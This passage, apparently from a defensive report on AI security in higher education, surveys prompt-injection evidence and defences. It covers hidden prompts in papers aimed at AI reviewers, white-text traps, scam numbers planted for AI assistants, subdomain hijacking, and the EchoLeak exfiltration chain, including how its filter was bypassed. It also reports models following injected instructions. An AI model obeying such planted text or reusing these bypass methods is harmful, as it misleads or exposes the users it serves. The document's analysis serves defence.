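Small models reading plain text followed the injection 8.0% of the time, the highest rate for any group. The rates for the longer formats are low partly because some models couldn't fit the whole page into their input and failed before they could follow any instructions. In six runs, a model warned about the injection and then followed it.

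Plain text matters most for a college, because software that builds a knowledge base commonly strips web pages down to their text. The 3.9% may be too low for that setting, because the model may never have received the injection in some of the plain-text runs. Stripping a page removes any command in the server's response headers.

However, Khodayari and colleagues asked the models only to write a summary and gave them no tools, so the results don't measure how often an agent would act on such text. Most of these injections were also written for scrapers in general, and 54 templates account for 95% of them. An attacker targeting a particular college's chatbot would probably succeed more often.

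The search also covered only known phrases, mostly in English, on public pages. It would have missed a planted page with a false refund deadline, which contains none of those phrases, and posts in a course forum, which requires a login. The web study therefore can't measure how common retrieval poisoning is, and it would also have missed the hidden keywords that dominate in résumés.

### Researchers who wrote to the reviewer

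Academics have also hidden instructions in their papers to manipulate AI reviewers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 such papers on the repository arXiv (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*). The instructions, in white or tiny text, told any AI reviewer to be favourable. Most of the papers were in computer science, and their lead authors came from 14 institutions, including Waseda, KAIST, Peking University and Columbia.

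Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, repeated the search within days and found 18 papers with hidden prompts. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained instructions to follow an outline for the whole review, with strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention. Seven papers had identically worded prompts, which suggests that authors copied from one another. Lin found no cases on four other repositories and none in published papers.

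The count of 18 doesn't show how common hidden text is. Conference submissions aren't public, so authors can add the text for reviewers and delete it before anyone else sees the paper. The count includes only authors who forgot to delete it or didn't think they needed to. No larger count seems to have replaced it, since *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a review from September 2026, still cites the 18. Searching for hidden text also misses papers rewritten to get higher scores from AI reviewers. In a study the review describes, such rewriting raised scores by an average of 0.45 points without changing the papers' science.

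Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, reports in *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* that one author defended hiding prompts as a countermeasure against "lazy reviewers" who use AI, while another withdrew his paper. The defence has some basis, because many journals forbid reviewers to use AI. But Lin points out that a real trap would use a neutral or plainly ridiculous instruction that didn't benefit the author. A trap also has to leave a recognisable sign, and a favourable review produced by a hidden prompt looks like any other, so the author would benefit without catching anyone. Lin classes hiding prompts as a questionable research practice, a category below outright misconduct, partly because some authors may have copied the text without much thought.

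The rules on using AI for peer review were inconsistent at the time. Among the top 100 medical journals, 46% banned it, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. Elsevier prohibited it, while Springer Nature permitted some use if reviewers disclosed it. AAAI, which runs a large AI conference, decided to give every paper submitted for 2026 an AI-written review, without a score, alongside the human ones. At a conference like that, an instruction hidden in a paper would reach the official AI reviewer as well as any AI tool that a human reviewer used to avoid doing the work.

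Informal tests gave mixed results on whether the instructions worked. The Dutch news agency HOP, whose article Cursor published, put one of the papers through two chatbots. Perplexity repeated the hidden praise almost word for word. ChatGPT recognised the paper from news coverage and condemned the trick, but recommended a strong accept after HOP slightly reworded the instruction. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of another such instruction, in which the model still listed weaknesses, though it would have reviewed the paper favourably even without the instruction. Lin found no effect when he explicitly asked the model for criticism. These tests involve a handful of papers, so they show only that the outcome depends on the wording and on what the reviewer asks for.

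### Teachers' traps as field tests

Lin also suggests that journals could hide harmless instructions in manuscripts to catch reviewers who use AI. Many teachers already set similar traps for students, usually by giving them an assignment with a hidden instruction to include an odd word. These traps are crude experiments, but they test ordinary chatbots used by people who don't know about the test.

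The best-known case comes from Alcorn State University in Mississippi in summer 2026. Jason Gibson, a history professor, added a line in white text to a midterm question about the Industrial Revolution, asking for a nonsensical mention of Madagascar. By his count, 32 of 35 students mentioned Madagascar in their answers, and they failed that part of the exam. He had expected "maybe ten or less", according to IBTimes UK's *Professor Goes Viral After Hidden AI Trap Exposes 32 ChatGPT Cheaters*. The numbers come from his TikTok videos, and The Daily Dot's *'Madagascar Has Nothing to Do With the Industrial Revolution'* notes that it couldn't verify them. But only two students contested their grades, according to TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026).

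Timothy Paustian, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, hid a request to mention the colour orange and caught 60 of 350 students. The news agency AFP reported the story, and The Jakarta Post published it.

A trap catches a student only if three things happen. The student pastes in the whole assignment, the chatbot follows the hidden line, and the student leaves the result in. So

$$\text{share caught} = P(\text{paste}) \times P(\text{follow}) \times P(\text{leave in})$$

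where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. None of the three can be more than 1, so none can be smaller than the share caught. At Alcorn State that share was 32/35, or 91%. If no innocent student was caught, the students' chatbots followed the hidden line at least 91% of the time.

The Wisconsin result is much less informative. The 17% could mean that 17% of students pasted in the assignment, every chatbot followed the instruction, and nobody checked the output. It could equally mean that 68% pasted it in, the chatbot followed the instruction for half of them, and half of those students deleted the orange.

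AFP's report says that current models ignore hidden prompts, or that more careful students remove them, but it doesn't cite a test. The claim about models is hard to reconcile with what happened at Alcorn State. Newer or paid models may well be better at ignoring hidden text, and nobody has reported which chatbots Gibson's students used. The claim about students is more plausible. Gibson got the idea from TikTok videos that warn students about hidden text, and a student who has seen one can find the text by reading the assignment after pasting it.

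The 91% rate is far above the web study's maximum of 8%, probably because of where the text sits. A student who pastes in an assignment puts the hidden line into the user's message, where models are trained to follow instructions. The line also doesn't conflict with the task, because a chatbot can write the essay and mention Madagascar. The web injections were inside a document and mostly told the model to abandon its task. When a teacher pastes the rubric and a student's essay into one chat message, any text the student hid in the essay has the same advantage of being in the user's message.

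### Students who see or hear the hidden line

HBCU Gameday's *At Alcorn State, AI isn't the enemy, students misusing it is* (2026) reports that one student got her grade changed after explaining that dark mode on her device had kept the hidden text from appearing. Her explanation is puzzling because the text was meant to be hidden. Dark mode usually shows pale text on a dark background, so it seems more likely to reveal a white instruction than to hide it, and a student who could see the instruction might reasonably follow it. Gibson still accepted that the word in her answer didn't prove she had used AI.

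Students who did not cheat could also fall into the trap. The Daily Dot reports that some Reddit users worry about people who copy an assignment into a word processor to work offline. Pasting often removes the colour, so the hidden line looks like part of the question.

Blind students face a more serious risk. Screen readers generally read text aloud whatever its colour, so a blind student would hear the instruction as part of the assignment, with no hint that it was hidden, and could be accused of cheating for following it. The same could happen to students with dyslexia who use text-to-speech software. No figures are available on how often this happens, but the risk follows from how the software works.

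Paustian's line was addressed to AI, so a student who heard it would at least know it wasn't meant for them. But Gibson's line, as The Daily Dot quotes it, told the reader to include the word.

### Coursework and college applications

None of these measurements covers injections in student submissions or college applications, the files a college would most want to know about, so any percentage for them is a guess. The résumés came from job seekers, the web injections mostly from site owners, and the manuscripts from researchers. Teachers' traps catch students whose chatbots obey hidden text, but they don't measure how many students hide text of their own. The study of 7,462 applications to a master's programme checked for AI writing but not for hidden text.

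The rate of hidden text in college applications and coursework could be higher or lower than the 1% found in résumés. The risk of a misconduct case should discourage some enrolled students, and hidden text gains them nothing where a person does the marking. Some application forms accept essays only as plain text, which removes colour and size and would make a hidden sentence visible. But online videos and templates make the trick easy to copy.

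A college could check its own applications for manipulation cheaply, at least for PDFs, because Zhang and colleagues have published the code for both detectors. At the rates they report, running the rule-based detector on 20,000 applications would take under eight hours and cost about two dollars. If applicants behaved like the job seekers, it would flag around 200 files. Someone would have to open them all, because nearly 30 would probably be false alarms.

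## Incidents and disclosed flaws

A single real case proves that a failure can happen. It can also show how parts such as a web page, a search index and a chatbot's reply work together, which researchers usually test separately. But it can't show how often the failure happens, because nobody counts the times nothing went wrong.

People also choose which cases to publish. Security companies wrote several of the reports below, and alarming cases help them sell remedies, so independent confirmation is important.

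### False support numbers on university websites

In July 2025, the security company ZeroFox searched Bing for a travel company's contact details. One of the first results was a PDF of false details, hosted on the University of Michigan's shared drive. According to ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025), the drive held dozens of similar PDFs from the previous 24 hours, covering companies in several industries. ZeroFox also lists planted files on sites belonging to Washington University in St. Louis, Columbia, Texas A&M and the universities of Texas and Maryland.

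The scammers wrote their pages as questions a customer might ask, placed them on reputable sites and reposted the same text on forums such as Goodreads. They also published long lists of links to help search engines find the pages. ZeroFox found one of the false numbers both in a PDF on a University of Texas site and in an AI-generated answer on Google. ZeroFox says it reproduced the result with other numbers and brands, but it doesn't say how many it tried.

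Aurascape, which sells AI security products, reported a similar finding in December 2025. Its researchers asked an AI assistant for the official Emirates reservations number, and the assistant gave them a scam call centre's number and labelled it official. A question about booking a British Airways flight produced the same number. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results, gave several false numbers for Emirates. In other tests, the assistants gave the right number but still drew on pages that contained scam numbers.

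The planted text the two companies describe is a data injection. Its question-and-answer format probably helps it reach the model, as in the experiments on planted documents.

Aurascape believes this was the first real campaign to make AI systems recommend scam airline numbers. It may have been the first to involve airlines, but ZeroFox had described much the same method more than four months earlier, also using a travel company as its example.

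### What other people have confirmed

The best independent evidence is the case of Alex Rivlin, who runs a property company in Las Vegas. To book a shuttle to a cruise ship, he called a number that he says Google's AI Overview had highlighted. The person who answered knew the prices and pickup points, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. Two false charges appeared on his card the next day, though he got them reversed. The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) found that both Google and ChatGPT gave the same number as the customer service line of other cruise companies. Google said it had acted on several of the examples, and OpenAI said that many of the pages behind ChatGPT's answer seemed to no longer exist.

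That confirms that AI assistants repeat scammers' numbers. But the newspaper describes scammers posting on review sites and message boards, and doesn't mention university sites. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026), which summarises a Wired report, likewise says the numbers probably come from various low-profile sites.

Outsiders were getting PDFs onto university websites before AI Overviews existed. In June 2023, Tech Newsday's *Spam campaign targets government, websites with hacking ads* reported that scammers had posted PDFs advertising hacking services on official sites, including those of UC Berkeley, Stanford, Yale and the University of Washington.

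The weakest claim is that the university copies caused the assistants' answers, because the same numbers also appeared on forums, blogs and review sites, any of which could have been enough. Separating these causes would require removing the university PDFs, leaving everything else in place and checking whether the answer changed. ZeroFox describes no such test. It says that Gemini and Copilot score sources by domain and generally rate .edu and .gov addresses as more trustworthy, but it gives no source for this.

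The results also change over time. Gizmodo tried to reproduce Aurascape's finding and couldn't. Perplexity, which had given Aurascape the false Emirates number, now warned that many of the numbers online were unreliable and referred the reporter to the airline's website. One journalist's quick test doesn't show that the problem is gone, but it suggests that developers can reduce it for a question that has drawn attention.

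ZeroFox's analysts rated the matter's criticality "low". The company's marketing article by Maddie Bullock in *SEO Poisoning* calls the same findings "a trust crisis unfolding in real time". The analysts' rating seems more accurate.

The planted PDFs still matter to a college that runs its own enquiry chatbot. ZeroFox advises universities to put logins or anti-bot checks on pages that accept uploads, which suggests that some of the files arrived through a form open to anyone. A chatbot that indexes every PDF on the college's site could index these too. A false Emirates number would do little damage, because few students ask their college how to call an airline. But they do ask how to reach support for their email, software or loan company, and a planted PDF about one of those could well be the closest match to the question. This is an inference, and neither ZeroFox nor Aurascape reports that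 it has happened.

### Subdomains that nobody was looking after

In April 2026, Alex Shakhov, who founded a cybersecurity consulting firm, found that someone had taken over subdomains of MIT, Harvard, Stanford, Columbia and many other US universities. EdScoop's *Threat actor hijacked subdomains at 30+ major universities, researcher found* reports that the hijacked subdomains served pornographic spam, which Google had indexed. The article gives the total as 34 subdomains but also names 34 institutions. The figure probably counts institutions, in which case the number of subdomains was higher, though it's possible that each institution lost exactly one.

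A subdomain is a name that an organisation adds in front of its main address, as in robotics.college.edu. The Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book, holds a record for each one that browsers use to find the site. Often a cloud company hosts the site, and the record, called a CNAME, points to another name at that company. Hijacking such a subdomain can then take very little effort.

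1. A research group builds a project website with a cloud company and picks a name for it there. The college's IT office adds a record that points robotics.college.edu to that name.
2. The project ends, and the group closes its cloud account. The cloud company makes the name available again.
3. Nobody tells the IT office, so the record stays and now points to nothing.
4. A stranger opens an account with the same cloud company and takes the name. Anyone who visits robotics.college.edu now sees the stranger's pages, under the college's address.

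The stranger never breaks into the college's systems or learns a password. In a blog post quoted by EdScoop, Shakhov blames the lack of reminders, since a CNAME record has no expiry date and nobody gets an alert when its target stops responding. He adds that most university IT departments have no full list of their subdomains. Rudgers (2026) writes in *Dangling CNAMEs* that the hijacked pages also included fake CAPTCHA tests, malicious downloads and tech-support scams. Rudgers works in marketing for a company that monitors such records, but her explanation of the cause agrees with Shakhov's.

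Subdomain hijacking, unlike most incidents in this section, has been measured in a peer-reviewed study. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024) monitored cloud-hosted addresses for three years, in a set that grew from 1.5 million to 3.1 million. They found 20,904 hijacks, including 264 university subdomains between May 2020 and 2023. Their starting list had 9,933 university domains, so the detected hijacks affected at most 2.7% of the list, assuming each subdomain belonged to a different university. The share of universities with detected hijacks is lower because some lost several subdomains, but the researchers could only recognise hijacks that matched patterns they had already identified.

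Every hijack they found used a cloud service that lets customers choose their own names. None used the services that assign addresses at random, where an attacker would have to keep trying for the right one. A cloud company could therefore prevent most of these hijacks by adding a random string to each name.

About three-quarters of the abuse was search-engine manipulation, in which attackers use a respected address to raise other pages' rankings. This is why they want university subdomains even when nobody visits the original project any more.

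### From a hijacked page to a campus chatbot

A chatbot that copies every page under the college's domain could take in pages like these. None of the reports on the hijacks mentions this happening, but the steps are easy to follow, and published measurements provide some evidence about most of them.

The software that builds the knowledge base first has to find the page. Crawlers usually follow links, so they might miss a subdomain that nothing links to. But a staff page is likely to link to an old research project, and a list of everything Google has indexed under the college's domain would include the hijacked pages. A chatbot that reads only approved addresses would never receive them.

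The page also has to be online when the crawler visits. In the study by Frieß and colleagues, the owners fixed many of the hijacks within 15 days, but more than a third lasted longer than 65 days and some lasted over a year. If a crawler visits every $T$ days and a hijacked page is up for $L$ days, starting at a random moment, the chance that the crawler collects it is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{L}{T}\right)$$

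With a monthly crawl, that gives about 50% for a page that lasts 15 days and 100% for one that lasts 65.

Staff who check a suspicious subdomain may see nothing alarming. Frieß and colleagues first noticed the hijacks because many sites showed similar maintenance notices, with thousands of other pages behind them. The hijacked sites whose pages they could count had 31,810 on average, more than some small colleges publish. Whoever runs the crawler would notice the jump if they checked the page count.

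Most of these pages would fail at the last step. Two-thirds of the hijacked sites that Frieß and colleagues classified promoted gambling, and the software would not fetch pages about slot machines, or pornographic spam, for a question about the refund deadline. The tech-support scams that Rudgers mentions are closer to what students ask about, and someone who wanted to mislead students about fees could put a fake fees page on a hijacked subdomain as easily as a casino advert.

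The April hijacks probably had little or no effect on campus chatbots, but they show that outsiders could have published a page under the addresses of more than 30 universities. Laboratory experiments on retrieval attacks usually assume that an attacker can do this.

A public AI assistant has presented hacked university pages as genuine. *Stanford subdomains targeted by black-hat SEO attacks* (The Stanford Daily, May 2026) reported that several Stanford sites had been sending visitors to a scam site that sold weight-loss pills and pretended to be Fox News. A summary by Google's Gemini on rapid weight loss listed the hacked pages as official Stanford websites. The university took the pages down after the newspaper's reporters contacted it. The Stanford Daily is a student newspaper and has no security product to sell.

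The cause is unclear. Researchers at Stanford suggested a compromised code library, a badly configured server or a hijacked web application, and none is quoted as blaming an abandoned DNS record. One of the sites belonged to the university's Department of Public Safety, which a campus chatbot ought to include, so a college that excluded only old project sites from its index would still have copied it.

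Stanford may not want to close off this route entirely. Kimberly Ruth, a doctoral student in computer security there, told the newspaper that stricter controls would make it harder for research and student groups to run their own sites. This is a fair objection to locking down the whole domain, but it applies much less to limiting what the chatbot reads, since a robotics group could still publish whatever it likes without the chatbot using its site to answer questions about tuition fees.

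### EchoLeak

The clearest case involving email is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a user's messages, files and chats. Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, disclosed the flaw in June 2025 under the name EchoLeak. An outsider could send one email that made Copilot pass private information to a server they controlled, and the recipient didn't have to open the email or click a link.

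The attack combined several steps:

1. The email arrived in the user's mailbox, where Copilot's search could find it like any other message.
2. The user later asked Copilot a work question on a related subject. The software fetched the hostile email and gave it to the model along with genuine material.
3. The model followed the instructions in the email and wrote a reply that included the address of an image. The address contained private information from the other material.
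4. The user's software loaded the image automatically, and the request for it carried the information out.

Microsoft had safeguards at more than one of these points, including a filter for injected commands and restrictions on outside links and images. Aim's researchers bypassed each of them. They got past the filter by writing the instructions as if for the human recipient.

EchoLeak shows that a chatbot with no tools can do worse than give a bad answer. Displaying Copilot's reply was enough to send data out, so the attack didn't require Copilot to have permission to send email or edit files. A college that asks a vendor only which actions its assistant can take would miss this risk. It also needs to ask what the software does with the assistant's output, such as whether it loads images from outside addresses.

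Aim had reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers before the disclosure, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and said it knew of no affected customers. The evidence is stronger than for the planted phone numbers in one respect, because the product's maker accepted the finding, but it shows only that the method works.

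In a university, the harm would depend on whose mailbox received the email, because Copilot can search only what that user's account can open. For a first-year student, that is mostly their own coursework, but an adviser's account might hold medical notes and extension requests from hundreds of students. The repair closed this route, but the model's underlying weakness remains, so a similar attack could work wherever other software provides a way to send data out.

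### The Canvas breach

Agents and tutors that work inside an LMS depend on the security of the LMS. Instructure, which makes the LMS Canvas, reported on 1 May 2026 that it had "experienced a cybersecurity incident perpetrated by a criminal threat actor". According to Times Higher Education's *Personalised phishing attacks likely after global Canvas hack* (2026), the attack compromised information security at up to 9,000 institutions, and the thieves may have taken data on 200 million users.

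A week later, a group called ShinyHunters claimed in a ransom note that it had hacked Instructure "again", and complained that the company had responded to the earlier attack with security patches instead of contacting the group. CNN's *Canvas hack* (2026) quotes the note, but the group wanted money and had reason to exaggerate its access.

This incident was not an attack on an AI tool, but it matters here because designers tend to treat course pages as the college's own words. Even a design that separates trusted from untrusted text would normally treat a module's page on deadlines as trusted. An intruder who could edit that page could change the answers of an AI tutor that answers from it, for a whole class. The altered text would not have to compete with genuine passages, because it would replace them. The tutor would spread the damage rather than cause it, since students who read the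 page themselves would also be misled.

Stolen data can also help an attacker who hasn't altered any of it. Times Higher Education reports that institutions told staff and students to expect more sophisticated phishing, since real personal data can make messages more convincing. The same details could help an injection aimed at an email agent. A message that names the right course and lecturer looks more like ordinary college mail, both to a person and to software that searches a mailbox for messages on that subject. Nobody has reported such an attack with the Canvas data, and fooling students directly may well be easier.

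### The missing cases from colleges' own tools

None of these incidents involves a chatbot, AI grader or admissions tool that a college runs. The false phone numbers and the Stanford pages appeared in public assistants, EchoLeak was a flaw in a general office product, and the Canvas thieves attacked a database. The closest real case of students manipulating a grader is from 2020, when pupils typed lists of keywords into Edgenuity, a school platform whose scorer was much simpler than a language model. Brinnae Bent's students at Duke talked a chatbot into giving them better grades, but she had assigned them the task.

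Colleges' tools may be unsafe even if few cases are public, because a case becomes public only if the manipulation works, somebody notices it, and that person tells a reporter or writes it up. A student who gets a better mark from a hidden sentence has good reason to keep quiet. If a teacher finds the sentence, the matter usually goes to a misconduct panel, which meets in private. When manipulation makes a chatbot give a wrong deadline, the error looks like an ordinary mistake, so staff may correct the page it came from without asking who wrote it.

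The lack of public reports is weak evidence of how often manipulation succeeds. Suppose that each successful manipulation has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming public. After 500 successes, the chance that none has become public is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and a spectacular failure would be much more likely to reach the news than a quiet change of grade.

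Public assistants also get far more scrutiny. Reporters and security companies can test Google or Perplexity at any time, and a false answer there interests readers everywhere. Few outsiders test a particular college's enquiry chatbot, and none can test its AI grader without access to a course.

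## What protects each kind of college tool

No single product protects all five kinds of college tool, because the people who enter text into them have different access and want different things. Much of the protection comes from ordinary administrative decisions, such as what text reaches a model and what its output can do without a person's approval. Researchers have tried very few of these measures on a campus, so the evidence for most of them comes from experiments elsewhere.

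### Graders

The first change to make to an AI grader is to give it only the text that a human reader would see. The software can read the words from an image of each page, or it can drop any text hidden by its size, colour or position. Either step would remove the hidden commands that worked on all six chat assistants in the offline exam study. It would also make the fabricated grading examples much harder to use, because a student would have to leave thousands of extra words in plain view under a three-mark question. A student can still write a command in visible text, but anyone who opens the file can read it.

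No published experiment seems to have measured how much this step helps on its own. The step also removes image descriptions for blind readers along with the hidden commands, and software that reads text from an image may garble equations.

Two other precautions take little effort: marking each essay in a fresh session, and putting the rubric and any warning in the system instructions, ahead of the essay. A college can also add a guard model, which worked better than warnings in most of the tests by Li and colleagues, but it is hard to decide what to do when the model flags someone.

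### When a guard model flags an essay

PIGuard caught 88% of the machine-refined commands in those tests, and 99.5% of its alarms were correct. The second figure depends on how many answers contained an injection, which in this test was about half. So take 100 injected answers and 100 clean ones. PIGuard catches 88 of the injected ones. If those 88 make up 99.5% of its alarms, the number of false alarms is

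$$\frac{88}{0.995} - 88 \approx 0.44$$

That is 0.44 out of 100 clean answers, a false-positive rate of 0.44%.

If a college receives 10,000 submissions and 1% of them contain an injection, PIGuard catches 88 of those 100. It also flags 0.44% of the 9,900 honest submissions, or about 44, so about a third of its 132 flags are wrong.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of submissions contains an injection, the guard catches a share $r$ of those, and its false-positive rate is $f$, then the share of flags that are wrong is

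$$\frac{f(1-\pi)}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The result changes enormously with $\pi$, as the table shows for 10,000 submissions.

| Submissions with an injection | Caught | Honest students flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 44 | 88% |
| 100 | 88 | 44 | 33% |
| 500 | 440 | 42 | 9% |

The 1% rate in the middle row comes from job seekers' résumés, because nobody has measured the rate in coursework. Using it probably makes PIGuard look better than it is. More than nine in ten of the résumés counted in that 1% hid skills or other content without a command, and general-purpose detectors did badly on them. This test of PIGuard used hidden commands, which appeared in only about seven résumés in 10,000. If students hid commands at that rate, seven in eight flags would be wrong.

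The false-positive rate is reported to two decimal places, but it is less certain than that. Because the published figures are rounded, the number of honest students flagged could be anywhere from 39 to 48. Most of the clean answers in the test also came from schoolchildren. Cybersecurity students writing honest essays about prompt injection might well set off the guard more often than twelve-year-olds explaining a chemical reaction.

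A flag should therefore prompt a review rather than be treated as proof. Someone has to open the file, find the text that triggered it and ask the student about it. Even if the text is a real injection, the student may not have added it, since templates and passages copied from web pages can contain hidden text. The hidden-text detectors developed for résumés help here because they can show the reviewer the particular excerpt. At ten minutes a file, 132 reviews would take 22 hours, which is tolerable compared with the work of marking 10,000 essays. A person should also mark the flagged work.

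### How well people correct a suggested mark

Human review is the usual remedy for manipulation that the filters miss. In *AI Prompt Injections*, the law firm Mintz calls it "the single most important safeguard" for hiring tools. For grading, a large experiment has now tested whether reviewers correct a wrong score, and its results may be awkward for both supporters and critics of human review.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work in their own subject with a score of 5 out of 10. The score was always wrong, because the work deserved either an 8 or a 2. The researchers labeled the score as coming from either an AI grader or a human colleague. Each teacher then gave a final grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one.

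*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when the score was too low, teachers' final grades were 22% further from the correct one if the label said AI. When the score was too high, the label made no statistically detectable difference. The headline of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes only the first result.

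The second result is the relevant one for manipulation because an injection raises a mark. It is mildly encouraging, since teachers seem no worse at correcting an inflated mark from an AI than one from a colleague. But they could correct both equally well and still leave both too high.

The experiment also helped reviewers by giving each teacher a checklist that labelled all five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect, so they could work out the right grade by counting. A lecturer checking an AI-graded essay has to find the weaknesses alone, often alongside a fluent AI comment that there are none. The researchers accept that real grading is more ambiguous and hurried. Humanities teachers deferred to the AI slightly more than science and maths teachers, which hints that suggested marks may influence teachers more where the criteria are subjective.

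Dolan also reports that younger, better-educated and more tech-confident teachers deferred most to harsh AI scores. They are probably the teachers who would volunteer to pilot an AI grader. Teachers deferred to these scores even though most said they didn't want to use such a tool, and they rated it less fair and less competent than a colleague.

A strict grading prompt can mark down honest students' work. Appealing to a person who hasn't seen the AI's score gives some protection to these students and to those whom a guard model has wrongly flagged. Appeals don't catch successful prompt injections, because students have little reason to appeal a mark that is too high.

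Double-marking a sample of scripts can find those with injected instructions. The second marker should grade the work before seeing the AI's score, so that the score can't influence them. If 100 of 10,000 scripts contained injections, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. Sampling more heavily among high marks would do better. If all 100 were among the 2,000 scripts with the highest marks, double-marking 1,000 of those would include about 50. But some students only want to pass, so part of the sample should come from just above the pass mark.

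### Enquiry chatbots

A college can choose what its chatbot reads, unlike what students write in their essays. The most useful measure is to limit the chatbot to a list of approved pages, each with an office responsible for it. The list should contain exact addresses, because approving the whole domain would have let in the hijacked subdomains at more than 30 US universities and the scam PDFs that outsiders uploaded to university sites.

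One reason to control entry is that the later defences do poorly on college material. A filter for suspiciously dense passages could delete honest FAQ entries, and an agreement check can't settle a question that only one genuine page answers. In Korn's experiment, a single planted passage changed 81.9% of the answers that a standard design otherwise got right. Nobody has measured how well approved lists work on a campus, and they can't help when an intruder alters an approved page, as happened on Stanford's Department of Public Safety site.

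For the few facts that could cost students money if wrong, such as payment addresses, support numbers and refund deadlines, one office can keep a small table from which the model only selects a row. A planted page could then do little worse than make the chatbot select the wrong row.

The software should also record where each passage came from and when it last changed. The date alone is of little use, because a planted page disguised as a correction really is newer than the page it contradicts.

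Showing the source beside each answer lets a careful student check it. But a hijacked university page still has the university's name in its address, so the link could make a false answer look more official. The listed source may be more useful to staff tracing a mistake, if someone reports it to them. In their slides *Managing AI Risk in Higher Education Environments*, Robertson and Young, a risk manager and a compliance director at two US universities, recommend a feedback channel for wrong answers. In Flaherty and Custer's poll of campus technology chiefs, only 17% said their institution had a way to report safety concerns about AI.

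### Tutors

Giving a tutor the solution makes its hints more accurate, but a persistent student may then get the tutor to reveal it. If developers withhold the answer key, the tutor can't repeat it, however long the student keeps asking.

Withholding answer keys and similar material from an AI tutor protects only what the model couldn't work out without them. A strong model will solve a standard calculus exercise without a key, so withholding matters most for unpublished exam questions, marking schemes and answers that depend on the teacher's own data. It may also make the tutor's hints less reliable on hard problems.

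A developer who needs the answer key for accuracy can keep it in a separate checker, which compares each draft reply with the solution and never receives messages from the student. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, adding a second model to check replies cut one tutor's leak rate from 70% to 4%, even though that tutor still had the solution. A course chatbot that indexes homework solutions each week should receive them only after the deadline.

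How much protection a tutor needs depends on what it holds. Elaborate defences against giving away ordinary homework answers achieve little, because a student can paste the homework into another chatbot. Keeping other students' records out of the tutor's reach matters more. So does keeping the tutor's assessment of a student out of the final grade, because students have a reason to manipulate a conversation that earns marks.

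### Agents

An agent should have only the access its job requires. One that books advising appointments needs a calendar but not the gradebook. An agent that runs under an adviser's full account puts every advisee's record at risk, and Copilot posed a similar risk before Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. A separate account with narrow rights limits the loss even if the model follows instructions in a hostile email. The designs that separate planning from reading add a second barrier, because text in an email can't add a step to the plan.

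Access limits should cover output too. Blocking images from outside addresses would close the kind of route that EchoLeak used.

Actions that are hard to undo, such as sending student data outside the college, changing a mark or altering payment details, should wait for a person's approval. The list has to stay short, because overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Someone who may read five requests a day will start approving them without reading when there are 200.

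The content of the approval screen matters as much as its frequency. If the model writes a summary of the proposed action, a hostile email can influence the summary as well as the action. The software should instead show the actual recipient and the full message.

Logs are necessary because some harmful changes will look routine. They need to include the text the agent read before each action, because staff can't tell from the actions alone why the agent took them. Staff also need a quick way to reverse a change and switch the agent off.

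### Applicant screening

Colleges should not reject an applicant or make an offer based on a model's score alone. In the recruitment experiment, one sentence of praise moved an average candidate close to first place in DeepSeek's ranking, which pushed other candidates down.

Having a person sign each decision isn't enough to meet this rule. Suppose 5,000 people apply and staff read only the 1,000 applications with the highest scores. A person makes every offer, but the college rejects the other 4,000 applicants based on the model's scores alone. Staff could test the cut-off by reading a random 200 of the rejected applications without seeing the scores. If they would have shortlisted many of them, the ranking is failing, whether through manipulation or ordinary error.

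Hidden text is easy to guard against, since the rule-based detector from the résumé study costs very little to run. Mintz says that some recruitment software also strips formatting, which can expose hidden text to reviewers. The firm repeats the figure that 1% of résumés contain hidden injections and says the number is growing, although the share in that study had fallen since 2024.

The college should publish a rule against hidden text and let applicants explain themselves before it penalises them. Courts have also begun to punish the use of hidden text. Mintz describes a Brazilian court that fined two lawyers for hiding white text in a petition to steer the court's AI tools.

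A filter that removed visible flattery would also remove much of a typical personal statement. A college can reduce the flattery's influence by taking facts such as courses and grades from transcripts that schools send directly, and by leaving the personal statement to human readers.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the rules, including a list of uses in education. The table summarises examples from the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*.

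| Tool | Classification |
|---|---|
| Grader that proposes marks counting towards a final evaluation | High-risk |
| System that evaluates applications for admission | High-risk |
| System that decides eligibility for scholarships | High-risk |
| Learning assistant whose reports help a teacher set grades | High-risk |
| Pronunciation tutor whose feedback only students use | Not high-risk |
| Chatbot that gives general admissions information | Not high-risk |
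| Software that translates, indexes or organises application files | On the list of uses, but exempt as preparatory or narrow work |

A tool's risk class depends on its influence over decisions about people, not on how easily someone can manipulate it. An enquiry chatbot stays outside the high-risk class even if strangers can plant pages in its knowledge base.

The exemption for organising files is odder, because it can cover software that extracts details from résumés and cover letters into structured fields. During extraction, a skill written in invisible text becomes part of the applicant's record, and staff who later read the list of skills would have no sign that it had been hidden.

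Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a grader out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, although the Act requires human involvement in high-risk systems. These readings come from draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, with comments open until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The Commission warns that its examples aren't exhaustive.

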